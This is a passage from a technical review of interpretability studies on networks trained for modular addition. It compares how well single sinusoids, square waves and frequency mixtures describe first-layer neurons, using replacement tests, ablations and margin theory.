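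∫ h(φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π,

which is largest when c is the correct answer. The derivation depends on the neurons having a single frequency, because otherwise they would not all be samples of the same curve.

In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the cluster. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error that doesn't require running every input pair. The curve h changes by at most 2 for each radian of φ, so the gaps between the neurons' phases limit the error of the rectangle approximation. This bound is much looser, at 48% to 70%, but any value below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. Among the 100 networks with matching frequencies, the measured error was below 10% in 295 of 358 clusters.

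The phases are unevenly spaced. In the cluster for frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. The two numbers would be about equal if the phases were independent and random, so these phases are only slightly more evenly spaced than random ones. The approximation works mainly because there are many neurons.

With the common factor restored, the integral gives logits proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), the pattern that Zhong and colleagues associate with "Pizza". But the simpler "Clock" pattern, cos(w(a + b − c)), fit the main network's logits better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. The integral doesn't explain this difference, which Yip and colleagues attribute to the secondary frequencies.

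In about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks, the largest secondary frequency was twice the dominant one. For a dominant frequency of 22 it appears as 15 (59 − 44). Its phase was close to 2φ plus half a cycle. If θ = wa + φ and the secondary amplitude is ε, the neuron's table is therefore

cos θ − ε cos 2θ.

Neurons that follow this pattern with similar ε all have the same wave shape, a slightly distorted cosine with a lower peak and a deeper trough, and differ only in where the wave starts. The secondary frequency in these neurons is therefore part of the shape of a single signal.

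This small distortion still affects the answer. When a and b are half a cycle apart, their main waves cancel and the cluster's main contribution to the logits almost disappears, but the secondary waves do not cancel. With ε = 0.2 and the pairs closest to half a cycle apart, the main waves add up to at most 0.05, while the secondary ones reach 0.40. Yip and colleagues show that the secondary waves then add to the score of the correct answer, which makes up for the weak main term. A component with 4% of the variance overall can thus supply most of the signal on a small set of inputs.

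Yip and colleagues used only a width of 512 neurons, the smallest that McCracken and colleagues tested. Secondary frequencies may therefore be weaker in wider versions of the same transformer, and it is unclear how those versions would handle inputs half a cycle apart.

### Choices that change the verdict

Whether most neurons count as simple depends partly on what the researcher measures. With one-hot inputs, weights and preactivations give the same result once the bias is subtracted. With a learned embedding, the order of a neuron's weights has no meaning, so a DFT of the weights can't reveal periodicity in a or b. The researcher first has to multiply the weights by the embedding vectors to recover the two tables, one for a and one for b.

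Output weights can also affect a score meant to describe a neuron's input. *To grok or not to grok* calculates each neuron's IPR by averaging three values, one for its weights in each of the two input tables and one for its output weights. With the paper's modulus of 97, a neuron whose input weights form two perfect waves but whose output weights are random would score only about 0.68. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports networks that grok even though the weights linking some first-layer neurons to the output are not periodic, for example with modulus 27. This contradicts the idea that every neuron must match Gromov's full solution, but it doesn't show that those neurons have non-periodic preactivations.

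The analyst must also choose a threshold for the variance share. A 90% cutoff accepts neurons with a secondary frequency up to a third of the main amplitude, whereas a 99% cutoff allows only about a tenth. The exact cutoff matters little if the neurons fall into two well-separated groups. Swaroop found such a gap with a different periodicity score, and moving the threshold anywhere between 6 and 9 reclassified at most two neurons per network.

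A cutoff on the raw size of a DFT component is less reliable. McCracken and colleagues counted components with a magnitude between 7.5 and 30 in MLPs with moduli of 89 and 91 to estimate how often neurons mix several related frequencies. A simple neuron typically has one component above 60, so a component of 7.5 is at most an eighth of the main one and carries less than 2% of the variance. They describe the counts as approximate because neurons in one cluster can slightly alter the shared embedding, which leaves traces of that cluster's frequency in other neurons. Rescaling a neuron's input weights also changes the raw magnitudes but not the variance share.

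Finally, a plain count treats every neuron as equally important. Suppose 80% of a layer's neurons are simple, and the rest have similar activations but output weights a tenth as large. The simple neurons then supply more than 99% of the summed squared contributions to the logits. Real networks can be this uneven. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* found that, under weight decay, some output-layer weights shrank below 10⁻⁴¹ long after grokking, with no loss of test accuracy.

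Two further results suggest that less periodic neurons tend to matter less. Swaroop found that they had smaller output weights and that removing them barely reduced accuracy. The removal test is the stronger evidence, because the size of the output weights depends on how the neuron is scaled. *To grok or not to grok* trained networks with and without BatchNorm on data with 20% wrong labels. BatchNorm standardises each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned factor. The distribution of IPR was similar in both cases, but the networks with BatchNorm learned larger factors for neurons with high IPR, which gave the periodic neurons more influence.

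However, accuracy is a coarse measure of a neuron's effect because it depends only on which logit is highest. The training loss also depends on the other logits. In networks that square their preactivations, *To grok or not to grok* found that neurons with low IPR help cancel unwanted terms in the logits when weight decay is weak. When weight decay is strong, secondary peaks in the periodic neurons' spectra help cancel these terms instead. Removing these neurons or peaks can increase the loss without changing accuracy.

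## Replacing neurons with fitted sinusoids

A sinusoid can account for 99% of a neuron's variance and still leave out something important to the network's computation. Suppose a cluster has 100 neurons, each with a main wave of height 1 and a residual wave of height 0.1, which is about 1% of the variance. Leaving ReLU aside, suppose also that the next layer just adds these signals. If the main waves have random phases, they largely cancel, and their sum has a height of about 10. If the residual waves all have the same phase, their sum also has a height of 10, so the fits leave out a combined signal about as large as the one they capture.

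Similarly, the useful term cos(x + y) accounts for only about 11% of the variance in a simple neuron's output after ReLU. A fit with the two plain waves alone would have an R² of 0.74, but a network with one layer of neurons could not solve the task using that fit.

A replacement test checks for this directly by replacing the real signals with the fitted sinusoids and seeing whether the network still answers correctly. Researchers have used the same idea on larger models, including on neurons in the language model GPT-J.

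### The test step by step

1. Run the trained network on all n² pairs and store its logits.
2. Store the preactivations of every neuron in one layer.
3. Fit the chosen sinusoids to each neuron separately. The fit uses only the preactivations and no information about the correct answers.
4. For every pair, overwrite each neuron's preactivation with the fitted value.
5. Apply ReLU and run the rest of the network with its trained weights.
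6. Compare the new answers and logits with the old ones.

Each layer needs its own run because overwriting a layer's preactivations in an MLP removes the effect of all earlier layers. Replacing every layer at once would test only the last one.

If the network still gets the answers right after the replacement, it does not need the residuals to do so. Other shapes might also pass this test. In clean one-hot MLPs, for example, Swaroop found that cosine and square-wave replacements scored about the same. A failure is harder to interpret, because the residuals may carry part of the computation or the fit may have been too restrictive, for instance by forcing the same phase on both inputs. Repeating the test with a freer fit can separate these cases.

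A stricter version replaces the weights, including the output weights, and so tests Gromov's full solution. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* describes such a test on a one-hot MLP with n = 113 and 100 neurons. Replacing the weights of more than 90% of the neurons with cosines left accuracy above 80%, which supports the solution only partly. The small width may be part of the reason, since spreading 100 neurons over as many as 56 frequencies leaves few in each cluster to average out errors.

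### Networks of one to four layers

McCracken and colleagues ran the test on MLPs with learned embeddings and on both types of transformer, with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons each. They combined ten learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0025, with more than ten weight decays, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. For each combination they trained ten networks with different starting weights and data splits, for a total of over 1,000 networks per architecture and depth.

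A combination passes only if all ten networks still have 100% accuracy after the replacement. This rule is demanding, because if 5% of networks failed at random, only about 60% of combinations would pass, and even with a 1% failure rate only about 90% would. McCracken and colleagues report that many combinations pass and conclude that the simple-neuron description holds across training conditions. The rule assumes the networks had 100% accuracy before the replacement, so the result covers only settings in which training succeeded.

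The sinusoids that a layer needs depend on its position and on the architecture:

| Network | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency | plain waves in a and in b, at all the first layer's frequencies |
| Both transformers | one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency | the same plain waves, plus waves in a + b |

The fits for later layers are much more flexible. If the first layer uses four frequencies, the fit for a later neuron can use eight waves in an MLP (four in a and four in b) and twelve in a transformer. A pass in a later layer therefore doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single frequency.

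It may seem odd that plain waves suffice in the later layers of an MLP, since the first ReLU already produces second-order terms. But the next layer's weights can remove them. Take two simple neurons whose phases differ by half a cycle, so that one has the preactivation z = cos x + cos y and the other has −z. Then

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

Subtracting one output from the other recovers the plain waves exactly. Adding them gives |z|, which contains no plain waves. Its main terms are 0.54 cos(x + y) and 0.54 cos(x − y). A second-layer neuron can receive either kind of signal, depending on its weights. An MLP can therefore pass plain waves from layer to layer and combine a and b only at the last ReLU.

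Transformers tend to form the second-order terms earlier. McCracken and colleagues found that after the first layer, neither plain waves alone nor waves in a + b alone were enough to keep accuracy at 100%. Some neurons there are simple, some are second-order and some are mixtures. In transformers with two layers of 2,048 neurons, they also found that plain waves alone best fitted almost 100% of second-layer neurons under the best training settings, but such settings made up only a small part of the grid.

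Deeper networks also learned slightly fewer frequencies in almost all settings, yet had a lower loss and larger gaps between the right answer and the wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the plain-wave neurons in later layers repeat the first layer's work, which gives the network redundancy like that of an error-correcting code.

### A second-order term in the first layer

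McCracken and colleagues conclude that layer 1 "uses only simple neurons" in every architecture. A workshop summary by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, also says the first layers of all the networks they studied follow the simple-neuron model. In their longer paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report the second-order term in a few first-layer neurons of learned-attention transformers, though they say the simple-neuron formula still fits all first-layer neurons best.

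Both statements can be true, because the best of several fits need not be a complete one. Suppose a preactivation is cos x + cos y + γ cos(x + y), where γ is the height of the second-order term. The R² of three possible fits is then:

| γ | Plain waves only | Second-order wave only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

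The simple-neuron fit beats the purely second-order one until γ reaches about 1.41, where it explains only half the variance. A fit that allows both kinds of wave is always at least as good as either, so "best" here means best among the simpler alternatives. The claim that layer 1 uses only simple neurons is therefore too strong for learned attention, although it is a good approximation for most of them.

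Even a small second-order term can affect the logits. ReLU passes on about half of it, so with γ = 0.2 it adds roughly 0.1 to the amplitude of the useful wave cos(x + y), which would be 0.27 without it. A component with 2% of the preactivation's variance can therefore supply more than a quarter of the neuron's useful output. A replacement that drops this component would weaken the signal, but the network could easily stay at 100% accuracy.

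### Accuracy, loss and margins

In an idealised network, each logit is the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/59) over the four frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer about 1.9. The difference, called the logit margin, is 2.1, so a replacement could change every logit by as much as 1 in either direction without changing any answer. If it removed a whole cluster, and with it any one of the four frequencies, the correct answer would still win by at least 0.49.

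The loss would register such damage. Nanda and colleagues reported it for an earlier replacement test on their transformer, whose loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a margin of roughly 15 to 20. Halving that margin would multiply the loss by more than 1,000 and leave accuracy unchanged. They made several changes to the neurons' outputs after ReLU:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
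| 433 of the 512 neurons replaced by their fitted degree-2 polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the waves in a + b kept, at the five main frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten directions that their explanation uses kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Those ten directions removed and everything else kept | 5.27 |

The first replacement raised the loss by 3%, equivalent to a margin only 0.03 smaller. However, it left the other 79 neurons unchanged, and it does not test the simple-neuron formula because it was applied after ReLU. Keeping only the residual is a useful complement to any replacement test. The last row shows that this made the loss higher than 4.73, the loss of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability, so the residual could not solve the task by itself.

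A lower loss does not necessarily mean a better explanation, though. Keeping only the waves in a + b cut the loss by 77%, so the modified network no longer behaves quite like the original. Swaroop found a much more extreme case in one-hot MLPs trained with 30% wrong labels. These networks answered only 0.40% of new pairs correctly. Replacing their input and output weights with ideal waves that kept each neuron's dominant frequency and phases raised their accuracy on new pairs to 95.8%. The waves recovered a solution that was partly present in the weights, but they did not reproduce the networks' behavior.

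The test by McCracken and colleagues leaves less room for this kind of repair because it keeps the trained output weights and starts from networks that are already fully accurate. But starting at full accuracy also means the test cannot detect an improvement. Reporting how closely the new logits match the old ones would show changes in both directions.

### Cancelling errors and missing controls

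A layer can pass the replacement test even if sinusoids fit some of its neurons poorly, because errors can cancel. Suppose a cluster has 256 neurons, and replacing each one changes its contribution to a logit by a random 20%. The total contribution grows with the number of neurons, but the total of independent errors grows only with its square root, so the relative error of the sum is about 20%/16, or 1.3%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares the way neurons combine to a "majority vote", where the result can be right even when many individual votes are slightly off.

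A wide layer can work without finely tuned phases. Swaroop built ReLU networks from cosines with random phases and matching output weights, without any training. For n = 97, they reached an accuracy of 75% with 128 neurons, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. The random cosine networks in *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* reached perfect accuracy with 512 neurons. The layers in the grid experiment are twice as wide. Both constructions, however, use the full range of frequencies, unlike most networks with learned embeddings.

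The grid experiment lacks two controls that would show how much a pass depends on having the right sinusoids. The first would keep the fitted frequencies and heights but give every neuron a random phase. The trained output weights would no longer match the phases, so the useful waves would cancel and accuracy should fall to about chance, or 1.7% for n = 59. The second would give each neuron the frequency of a cluster other than its own.

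Testing smaller errors would show how precise the fit has to be. If both phases of each neuron have independent, normally distributed errors, the useful wave of a large cluster keeps about 76% of its height when the standard deviation is 30 degrees and 8% when it is 90 degrees. Since the 30-degree errors would weaken all clusters about equally, accuracy might not change, and only the loss or the margin would distinguish a precise fit from a rough one.

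*Grokking Can Be Steered* makes this kind of comparison for the frequencies in a network's input weights. It keeps or removes the strongest frequencies, then does the same with 20 random sets per network as a baseline, because removing any set of frequencies is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. With modulus 31, which has 15 frequencies, networks trained in the standard way needed an average of 6.7 of the strongest frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with DFC, an alternative learning rule, needed 9.3.

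### Noise and removal

McCracken and colleagues also perturbed the weights of a trained MLP, this time with n = 91. They multiplied every weight attached to the neurons in a cluster by eˢ, where s is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The loss remained stable even at σ = 0.225, where a change of one standard deviation makes a weight 25% larger or 20% smaller.

This tolerance makes passing the replacement test less surprising, since a network that works with such inaccurate weights should also work with slightly inaccurate sinusoids. But the noise is independent for each weight and tends to average out, whereas the fits may leave out the same component in every neuron, such as the secondary wave that Yip and colleagues found in most neurons of their transformers. Stability under noise is therefore not a substitute for the replacement test. The noise experiment also covers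 only one network.

In the same network, McCracken and colleagues removed growing numbers of randomly chosen neurons from one cluster at a time. Most clusters consisted of simple neurons, but some had just four neurons, each mixing several related frequencies. Deleting all four neurons of such a cluster barely affected accuracy, so a replacement test based on accuracy could hardly reveal a poor fit for these neurons.

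Deleting neurons can also provide a baseline for judging their replacements. If deleting a group of neurons raises the loss by 50% and replacing them with sinusoids raises it by 1%, the sinusoids preserve nearly all of the group's effect. If both raise it by 1%, the network barely uses those neurons on this task, and the test provides little evidence about what they compute.

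## Neurons that do not fit

McCracken and colleagues found one main exception in their networks, the four-neuron clusters whose removal has little effect on accuracy. They call the neurons in these clusters fine-tuning neurons, though the term is unrelated to fine-tuning a model. Swaroop found a much more common departure from the formula in one-hot MLPs, where most neurons have one clear frequency but their waves have flattened tops and bottoms. A minority of neurons in these MLPs have no clear frequency.

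### Mixtures of related frequencies

A simple neuron has one tall spike in its spectrum, while a fine-tuning neuron usually has three or more components of moderate size. In one MLP with n = 91, McCracken and colleagues found a fine-tuning cluster whose frequencies, from strongest to weakest, were 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7.

These are all multiples of 7, and 91 = 7 × 13. A table that repeats every 13 inputs repeats exactly seven times over 91 inputs, so its spectrum can contain only multiples of 7. The cluster has all six multiples of 7 among the 45 available frequencies. Conversely, any mixture of waves with these frequencies repeats every 13 inputs. Six cosines, six sines and a constant have 13 coefficients, enough to set a separate value for each remainder after division by 13. A neuron with only these frequencies can therefore have any response to a and b that depends only on their remainders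 modulo 13.

Such a neuron represents one feature, but its response is not a single sinusoid. The feature helps with the task because knowing the remainder of a + b modulo 13 narrows the answer from 91 candidates to seven.

A simple example has the same six frequencies in the same order. Suppose a neuron's table is 1 when the remainder modulo 13 is even and −1 when it is odd. Its variance is distributed as follows:

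| Frequency | 42 | 35 | 28 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 81.9% | 9.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The spectrum consists of frequency 42 and its odd multiples modulo 91, in decreasing strength, as in a square wave. Modulo 91, 3 × 42 = 126 is equivalent to 35, 5 × 42 = 210 is equivalent to 28, and 7, 9 and 11 times 42 give 21, 14 and 7. The trained neurons need not have exactly this shape, and their components are probably closer to each other in size than those of a square wave.

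McCracken and colleagues describe fine-tuning neurons both as mixtures of related frequencies and as waves whose frequency, after relabelling, is half of a whole number. The even-odd table fits both descriptions. It equals cos(πr), where r is the remainder, so it makes 6.5 cycles over the 13 remainders. The DFT contains only whole-number frequencies, so it represents this wave as a mixture of them.

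The relation is looser with other frequencies. McCracken and colleagues report that when a fine-tuning neuron for n = 91 contains frequency 15, multiples of 5 are more likely to appear as well. But 5 and 91 share no factor, so every frequency is a multiple of 5 modulo 91. For example, 55 × 5 = 275, which is equivalent to 2. When the modulus is prime, every frequency is a multiple of every nonzero frequency. In these cases, a relation between frequencies is meaningful only if the multiples are small.

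Still, the combinations are unlikely to be accidental, because simple clusters show the opposite tendency. A network that has learned frequency 2 is less likely to have learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues suggest that this is because clusters with related frequencies would raise the scores of the same wrong answers.

### How common they are and how much they matter

McCracken and colleagues searched 100,000 training runs and found fine-tuning neurons in about 25% of them. They warn that this percentage is approximate, because their cutoff on the size of DFT components misses some fine-tuning neurons and wrongly counts some simple ones. They also don't know how this percentage depends on training settings.

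Fine-tuning neurons probably make up a much smaller share of neurons than the quarter of runs in which they appear. For n = 91, each frequency appeared in about 10,000 runs, or roughly 450,000 clusters in total. The search for fine-tuning neurons found about 2,200 counts per frequency, or 99,000 in total. Each such neuron usually produces at least three counts, which suggests at most about 33,000 fine-tuning clusters, or 7% of all clusters. Their share of neurons is probably even smaller if clusters of four are typical.

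The cluster with n = 91 also contributed little unique information. The same network's most active cluster was a simple one with frequency 35. Because 35 is also a multiple of 7, that cluster too depends only on remainders modulo 13. Deleting the four fine-tuning neurons left it intact, which may be why accuracy barely changed.

Four neurons are also too few for the cluster to work well. If a and b both increase by 2, a cluster's contribution to the logits should shift by 4 positions and otherwise stay the same. McCracken and colleagues found that this was approximately true of the larger clusters, but less so of the fine-tuning cluster because it had so few neurons. They take the cluster as a sign that training had not reached the best possible solution.

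### Swaroop's networks and the periodicity score

Swaroop (March 2026) trained one-hot MLPs with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 15 random seeds. Each network trained on 30% of the 9,409 pairs with a weight decay of 1.0. The networks answered 99.98% of the remaining pairs correctly.

Swaroop sorted the neurons by a periodicity score, which is the largest DFT magnitude in a neuron's table divided by the average magnitude over all frequencies except the constant. For n = 97 there are 48 such frequencies, so a pure cosine's average is 1/48 of its maximum and its score is 48. Random tables score between 2 and 3.

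Most neurons scored above 7.5, and the rest scored below 5. Swaroop calls these two groups structured and unstructured. In a subset of three runs, an average of 233 of the 256 neurons (91%) were structured.

The score is good at detecting a dominant frequency but poor at identifying the shape of the wave. For n = 97, a perfect square wave scores about 16, and so does a cosine with random noise about a quarter as large as its height. The trained networks averaged 14.4, which is consistent with either. Networks with activation functions other than ReLU averaged 17 without having square waves.

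### Neurons without a clear frequency

Swaroop found that a neuron's two input tables and its output weights had the same dominant frequency in every structured neuron and in 95.94% of all neurons. About 91% of neurons were structured, so roughly half of the unstructured ones also had matching frequencies. If the three frequencies were independent and random, they would match in about one in 2,300 neurons. Many unstructured neurons therefore seem to contain a weak version of the same pattern, obscured by other components.

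Setting the outputs of the unstructured neurons to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average, or four pairs in 10,000. This result depends on the activation function. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, keeping only the structured neurons lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 95.6%, although only 14 neurons on average were unstructured.

Weight decay may be one reason such neurons matter little. In the one-hot networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which use GELU, another smooth activation function, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero during training. The few that grew had most of their variance at one frequency. Memana's counterexample for a single neuron shows that a neuron may also fail to settle on a frequency for other reasons.

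A neuron with a low score can still carry useful information. Swaroop also examined the networks when they first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, before they could solve new ones. None of the neurons in the three ReLU runs was structured yet, and the average periodicity score was 2.6, no higher than for random tables. But after Swaroop replaced the networks' weights with ideal waves, as he did for the networks trained with wrong labels, they solved about 85% of new pairs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, the chance level. The useful frequencies were already present, but they accounted for too little of the variance to raise the score.

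### How square the waves are

Swaroop describes the structured neurons' input tables as near-binary square waves, in which most weights are close to a high or a low value and intermediate values appear only near the points where the wave changes sign.

The variance share of 81% given earlier for a square wave follows from a short calculation. Let S(t) be 1 where cos t is positive and −1 where it is negative. Its average is 0 and its square is always 1, so its variance is 1. The height of the cosine at its main frequency is

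(1/π) ∫ S(t) cos t dt = (1/π) ∫ |cos t| dt = 4/π ≈ 1.27, with t running from −π to π.

A cosine of height h has a variance of h²/2, so the main frequency carries

(4/π)²/2 = 8/π² ≈ 81%

of the variance. The rest is at odd multiples of the main frequency. The component at three times the main frequency, called the third harmonic, is a third as high and carries 9%. The fifth harmonic is a fifth as high and carries about 3%.

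The trained tables lie between two ideal shapes, a cosine and a square wave. Swaroop measured bimodality, the fraction of a table's weights within 10% of its typical high or low value. The table below compares the trained tables' bimodality and harmonics with those of the two ideal shapes. The measured harmonics are the values the networks approached as the layers became wider.

| | Cosine | Trained ReLU networks | Square wave |
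|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of weights near the extremes | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Height of third harmonic, relative to main wave | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Height of fifth harmonic, relative to main wave | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Swaroop attributes the low harmonics to noise and to the intermediate values at the transitions. The transitions are the better explanation, because random noise does not lower harmonics on average. A wave with flat tops and bottoms joined by straight slopes comes close to the measurements. If the slopes take up a third of each cycle, the third harmonic is 0.22 and 70% of the values are near the extremes. A cosine explains 95% of this wave's variance, and a square wave explains 89%. By that measure, "near-binary" is somewhat too strong. A neuron with such tables would still pass a 90% cutoff for the variance share if it had little noise.

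Swaroop also tested the shape statistically. For each neuron, he calculated the average squared distance from its table to an ideal square wave and subtracted the distance to an ideal cosine. The difference was significantly lower in structured neurons than in unstructured ones in all 15 runs. This shows that structured neurons are closer to a square wave, relative to a cosine, than unstructured neurons are. Swaroop's conclusion that structured neurons fit a square wave better than a cosine would require testing whether the difference is below zero.

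### Why accuracy cannot settle the shape

Swaroop replaced the weights of the trained networks with ideal waves that kept each neuron's frequency and phases, all with the same height and without biases. The accuracy on new pairs was:

| Input weights | Output weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | As trained | 99.98% |
| Cosine | Cosine | 99.96% |
| Square | Cosine | 99.92% |
| Square | Square | 98.40% |

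With cosine output weights, both input shapes score above 99.9%, so the test cannot distinguish them. Networks that square their preactivations did not learn square waves, but they kept 100% accuracy when Swaroop gave them square input waves. Accuracy evidently depends much more on the waves' frequencies and phases than on their shape.

The shape of the inputs has a small effect when neurons are scarce. With ideal square waves in both inputs, a neuron's preactivation is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU passes on only the 2. The neuron is therefore active only when a and b both fall in the positive half of their cycles, which happens for a quarter of all pairs. Swaroop divided the neuron's average contribution to the correct answer's score by the standard deviation of that contribution, and got 0.299 for square inputs and 0.281 for cosine inputs. Since random errors average out with the square root of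 the number of neurons, square inputs need about 12% fewer neurons for the same reliability.

Networks that Swaroop built from random phases agree with this calculation. With 128 ReLU neurons, square-wave inputs gave 80% accuracy and cosine inputs 75%. With 64 neurons that square their preactivations, cosine inputs did better, giving 96% accuracy compared with 80% for square waves. Flatter waves therefore have a modest advantage with ReLU, which could lead training to favor them.

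### Comparing the training conditions

McCracken and colleagues found that a single sinusoid fits the vast majority of neurons, and that the secondary frequencies fade as the layer becomes wider. Swaroop found the opposite trend, with stronger third and fifth harmonics in wider layers. Both used ReLU, but much else differed between Swaroop's main experiment and the MLPs in the width experiment of McCracken and colleagues:

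| Setting | McCracken and colleagues | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | learned embedding with 128 values | one-hot |
| Modulus | 59 | 97 |
| Neurons | 512 to 16,384 | 256 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 90% | 30% |
| Optimiser | Adam with a penalty on squared weights | AdamW |
| Strength of penalty or weight decay | 0.00001 | 1.0 |

The modulus and the width are unlikely causes. Swaroop also found square waves at all seven other moduli tested, which ranged from 61 to 149, and at every width tested from 96 to 512 neurons.

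The input is a more promising candidate. With one-hot inputs, a neuron's table can take any shape without affecting other neurons. With a learned embedding, a neuron of frequency f can have a third harmonic only if the shared embedding contains the frequency 3f. These embeddings usually contain only a few frequencies, and weight decay discourages adding more. The restriction is not absolute, since most neurons in the transformers of Yip and colleagues had a weak wave at twice their main frequency, but it would discourage a strongly flattened wave.

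This also limits a claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who state as an empirical fact that simple neurons approximate the first layer well in MLPs with either learned or one-hot inputs. They cite McCracken and colleagues, whose sinusoid fits come from networks with learned embeddings and whose one-hot experiments count how many frequencies a network learns. Swaroop's results are from the one-hot setting, where the claim has the least support.

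One-hot inputs alone do not produce square waves, however. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, one-hot ReLU networks trained with AdamW for n = 23 had weights that matched fitted cosines almost perfectly. These networks used the same table for both inputs and trained on all pairs, with a learning rate a tenth of Swaroop's. A second experiment used 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2.0, twice Swaroop's, and still produced a clean single-frequency pattern, so strong weight decay is not enough either.

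ReLU does push the tables away from a pure cosine. When *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* started ReLU networks with a single frequency in each neuron, small components appeared in the input weights at three and five times that frequency. A short calculation shows where they come from. Suppose a neuron is simple and its output phase matches its input phases, and the network still gives all answers nearly equal scores. Let u be the angle of the wave at input a. Averaged over all b, training then changes the table entry for a in proportion to

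cos u · |sin u|.

The push is zero at the peak of the wave, where u = 0, because the neuron is active there for every b and its output weights for the different correct answers average to zero. The push is strongest at 45 degrees, halfway between the peak and the sign change, so the sides of the wave rise faster than its top and the wave flattens. For a neuron that squares its preactivation, the push is proportional to cos u, which preserves the wave's shape.

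This agrees with Swaroop's finding that networks with squared preactivations do not learn square waves, and with a theorem by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023). *Feature emergence via margin maximization* proves that when a network of this type separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin, every neuron has a single frequency. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU.

The optimiser, AdamW, may strengthen the effect. It shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, separately from the update that reduces the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW uses the whole training set at each step, as Swaroop's training did, and converges, the result meets the standard conditions for a minimum of the loss with the size of each weight capped at 1 divided by the weight decay. A penalty on squared weights discourages large weights especially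 strongly, whereas a cap lets a weight grow to the limit without penalty. Many weights might then end up at the positive or negative limit, which would look like a square wave.

But this explanation does not fit the numbers well. With a weight decay of 1.0, the cap is 1, and Swaroop's waves are typically only about 0.45 high. Swaroop also used the same optimiser and weight decay with four other activation functions, and none produced square waves. AdamW may contribute in combination with ReLU, but it can't be the whole explanation.

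Swaroop did not vary the optimiser, weight decay, share of training pairs or type of input. The most informative next experiment would be to add a learned embedding to his networks and change nothing else. If the harmonics disappeared, the embedding would explain the cleaner sinusoids that McCracken and colleagues found.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Whether most first-layer neurons are simple depends on which of three criteria one applies. The table shows how they classify the neurons discussed so far:

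| Neuron | One dominant frequency | One sinusoid | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simple neuron | yes | yes | yes |
| Cosine with a weak wave at twice its frequency | yes | nearly | yes |
| Flattened wave in Swaroop's networks | yes | depends on the cutoff | yes |
| Fine-tuning neuron with the multiples of 7, n = 91 | often weak | no | yes |
| Equal mixture of frequencies 14 and 5, n = 59 | no | no | no |

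The most lenient useful criterion is that one frequency clearly dominates the others. This is enough to sort neurons into clusters, and most neurons in every ReLU network described here meet it, including about 91% in Swaroop's. The exceptions are the unstructured neurons and some of the fine-tuning neurons. Removing either kind had little effect on accuracy in the ReLU networks where researchers tried it.

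The simple-neuron formula requires one sinusoid in each input. McCracken and colleagues give good evidence that most neurons in networks with learned embeddings, especially wide ones, come close to this. For one-hot ReLU networks the evidence is mixed. A flattened wave with a variance share of 95% passes a 90% cutoff but fails a 99% one, and a perfect square wave, with 81%, fails both. Real neurons also contain noise.

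Under the third criterion, a neuron is simple if it responds to one feature of each input, whatever the shape of the response. This is closest to what people usually mean by a single-feature unit, and it includes both the flattened waves and the neurons that depend only on remainders modulo 13. But the criterion needs a limit on the shape, because with a prime modulus, an input's position on the circle for frequency 14 identifies the input completely, so any table is a function of that position. One reasonable limit is that the table, after relabelling, rises once and falls once per cycle. A cosine and a square wave both meet this condition, but an equal mixture of frequencies 14 and 5 does not, because it has several peaks per cycle. Neither McCracken and colleagues nor Swaroop counted neurons this way, so the share that would qualify is unknown.

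## Why training tends to produce single-frequency neurons

A network can solve modular addition without single-frequency neurons. Morwani and colleagues describe one that squares its preactivations and fits every pair of inputs, although its weights spread over many frequencies. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why single-frequency neurons are so common. The training objective may favour them, or the path that the weights take from their random starting values may lead to them. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, but mostly for networks simpler than those in the experiments.

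### The solution with the widest margin

A network's margin is its smallest logit margin over all n² pairs. Larger weights give larger logits, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that if training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, the network's margin relative to that size approaches the maximum possible as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

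Morwani and colleagues proved what the widest-margin networks look like for modular addition. Their theorem assumes that

- n is an odd prime and the data include all n² pairs,
- the inputs are one-hot, and there is one layer of neurons without biases,
- each neuron squares its preactivation,
- there are at least 4(n − 1) neurons, or 232 for n = 59,
- the L₂,₃ norm measures the size of the weights. This norm takes the length of each neuron's full list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

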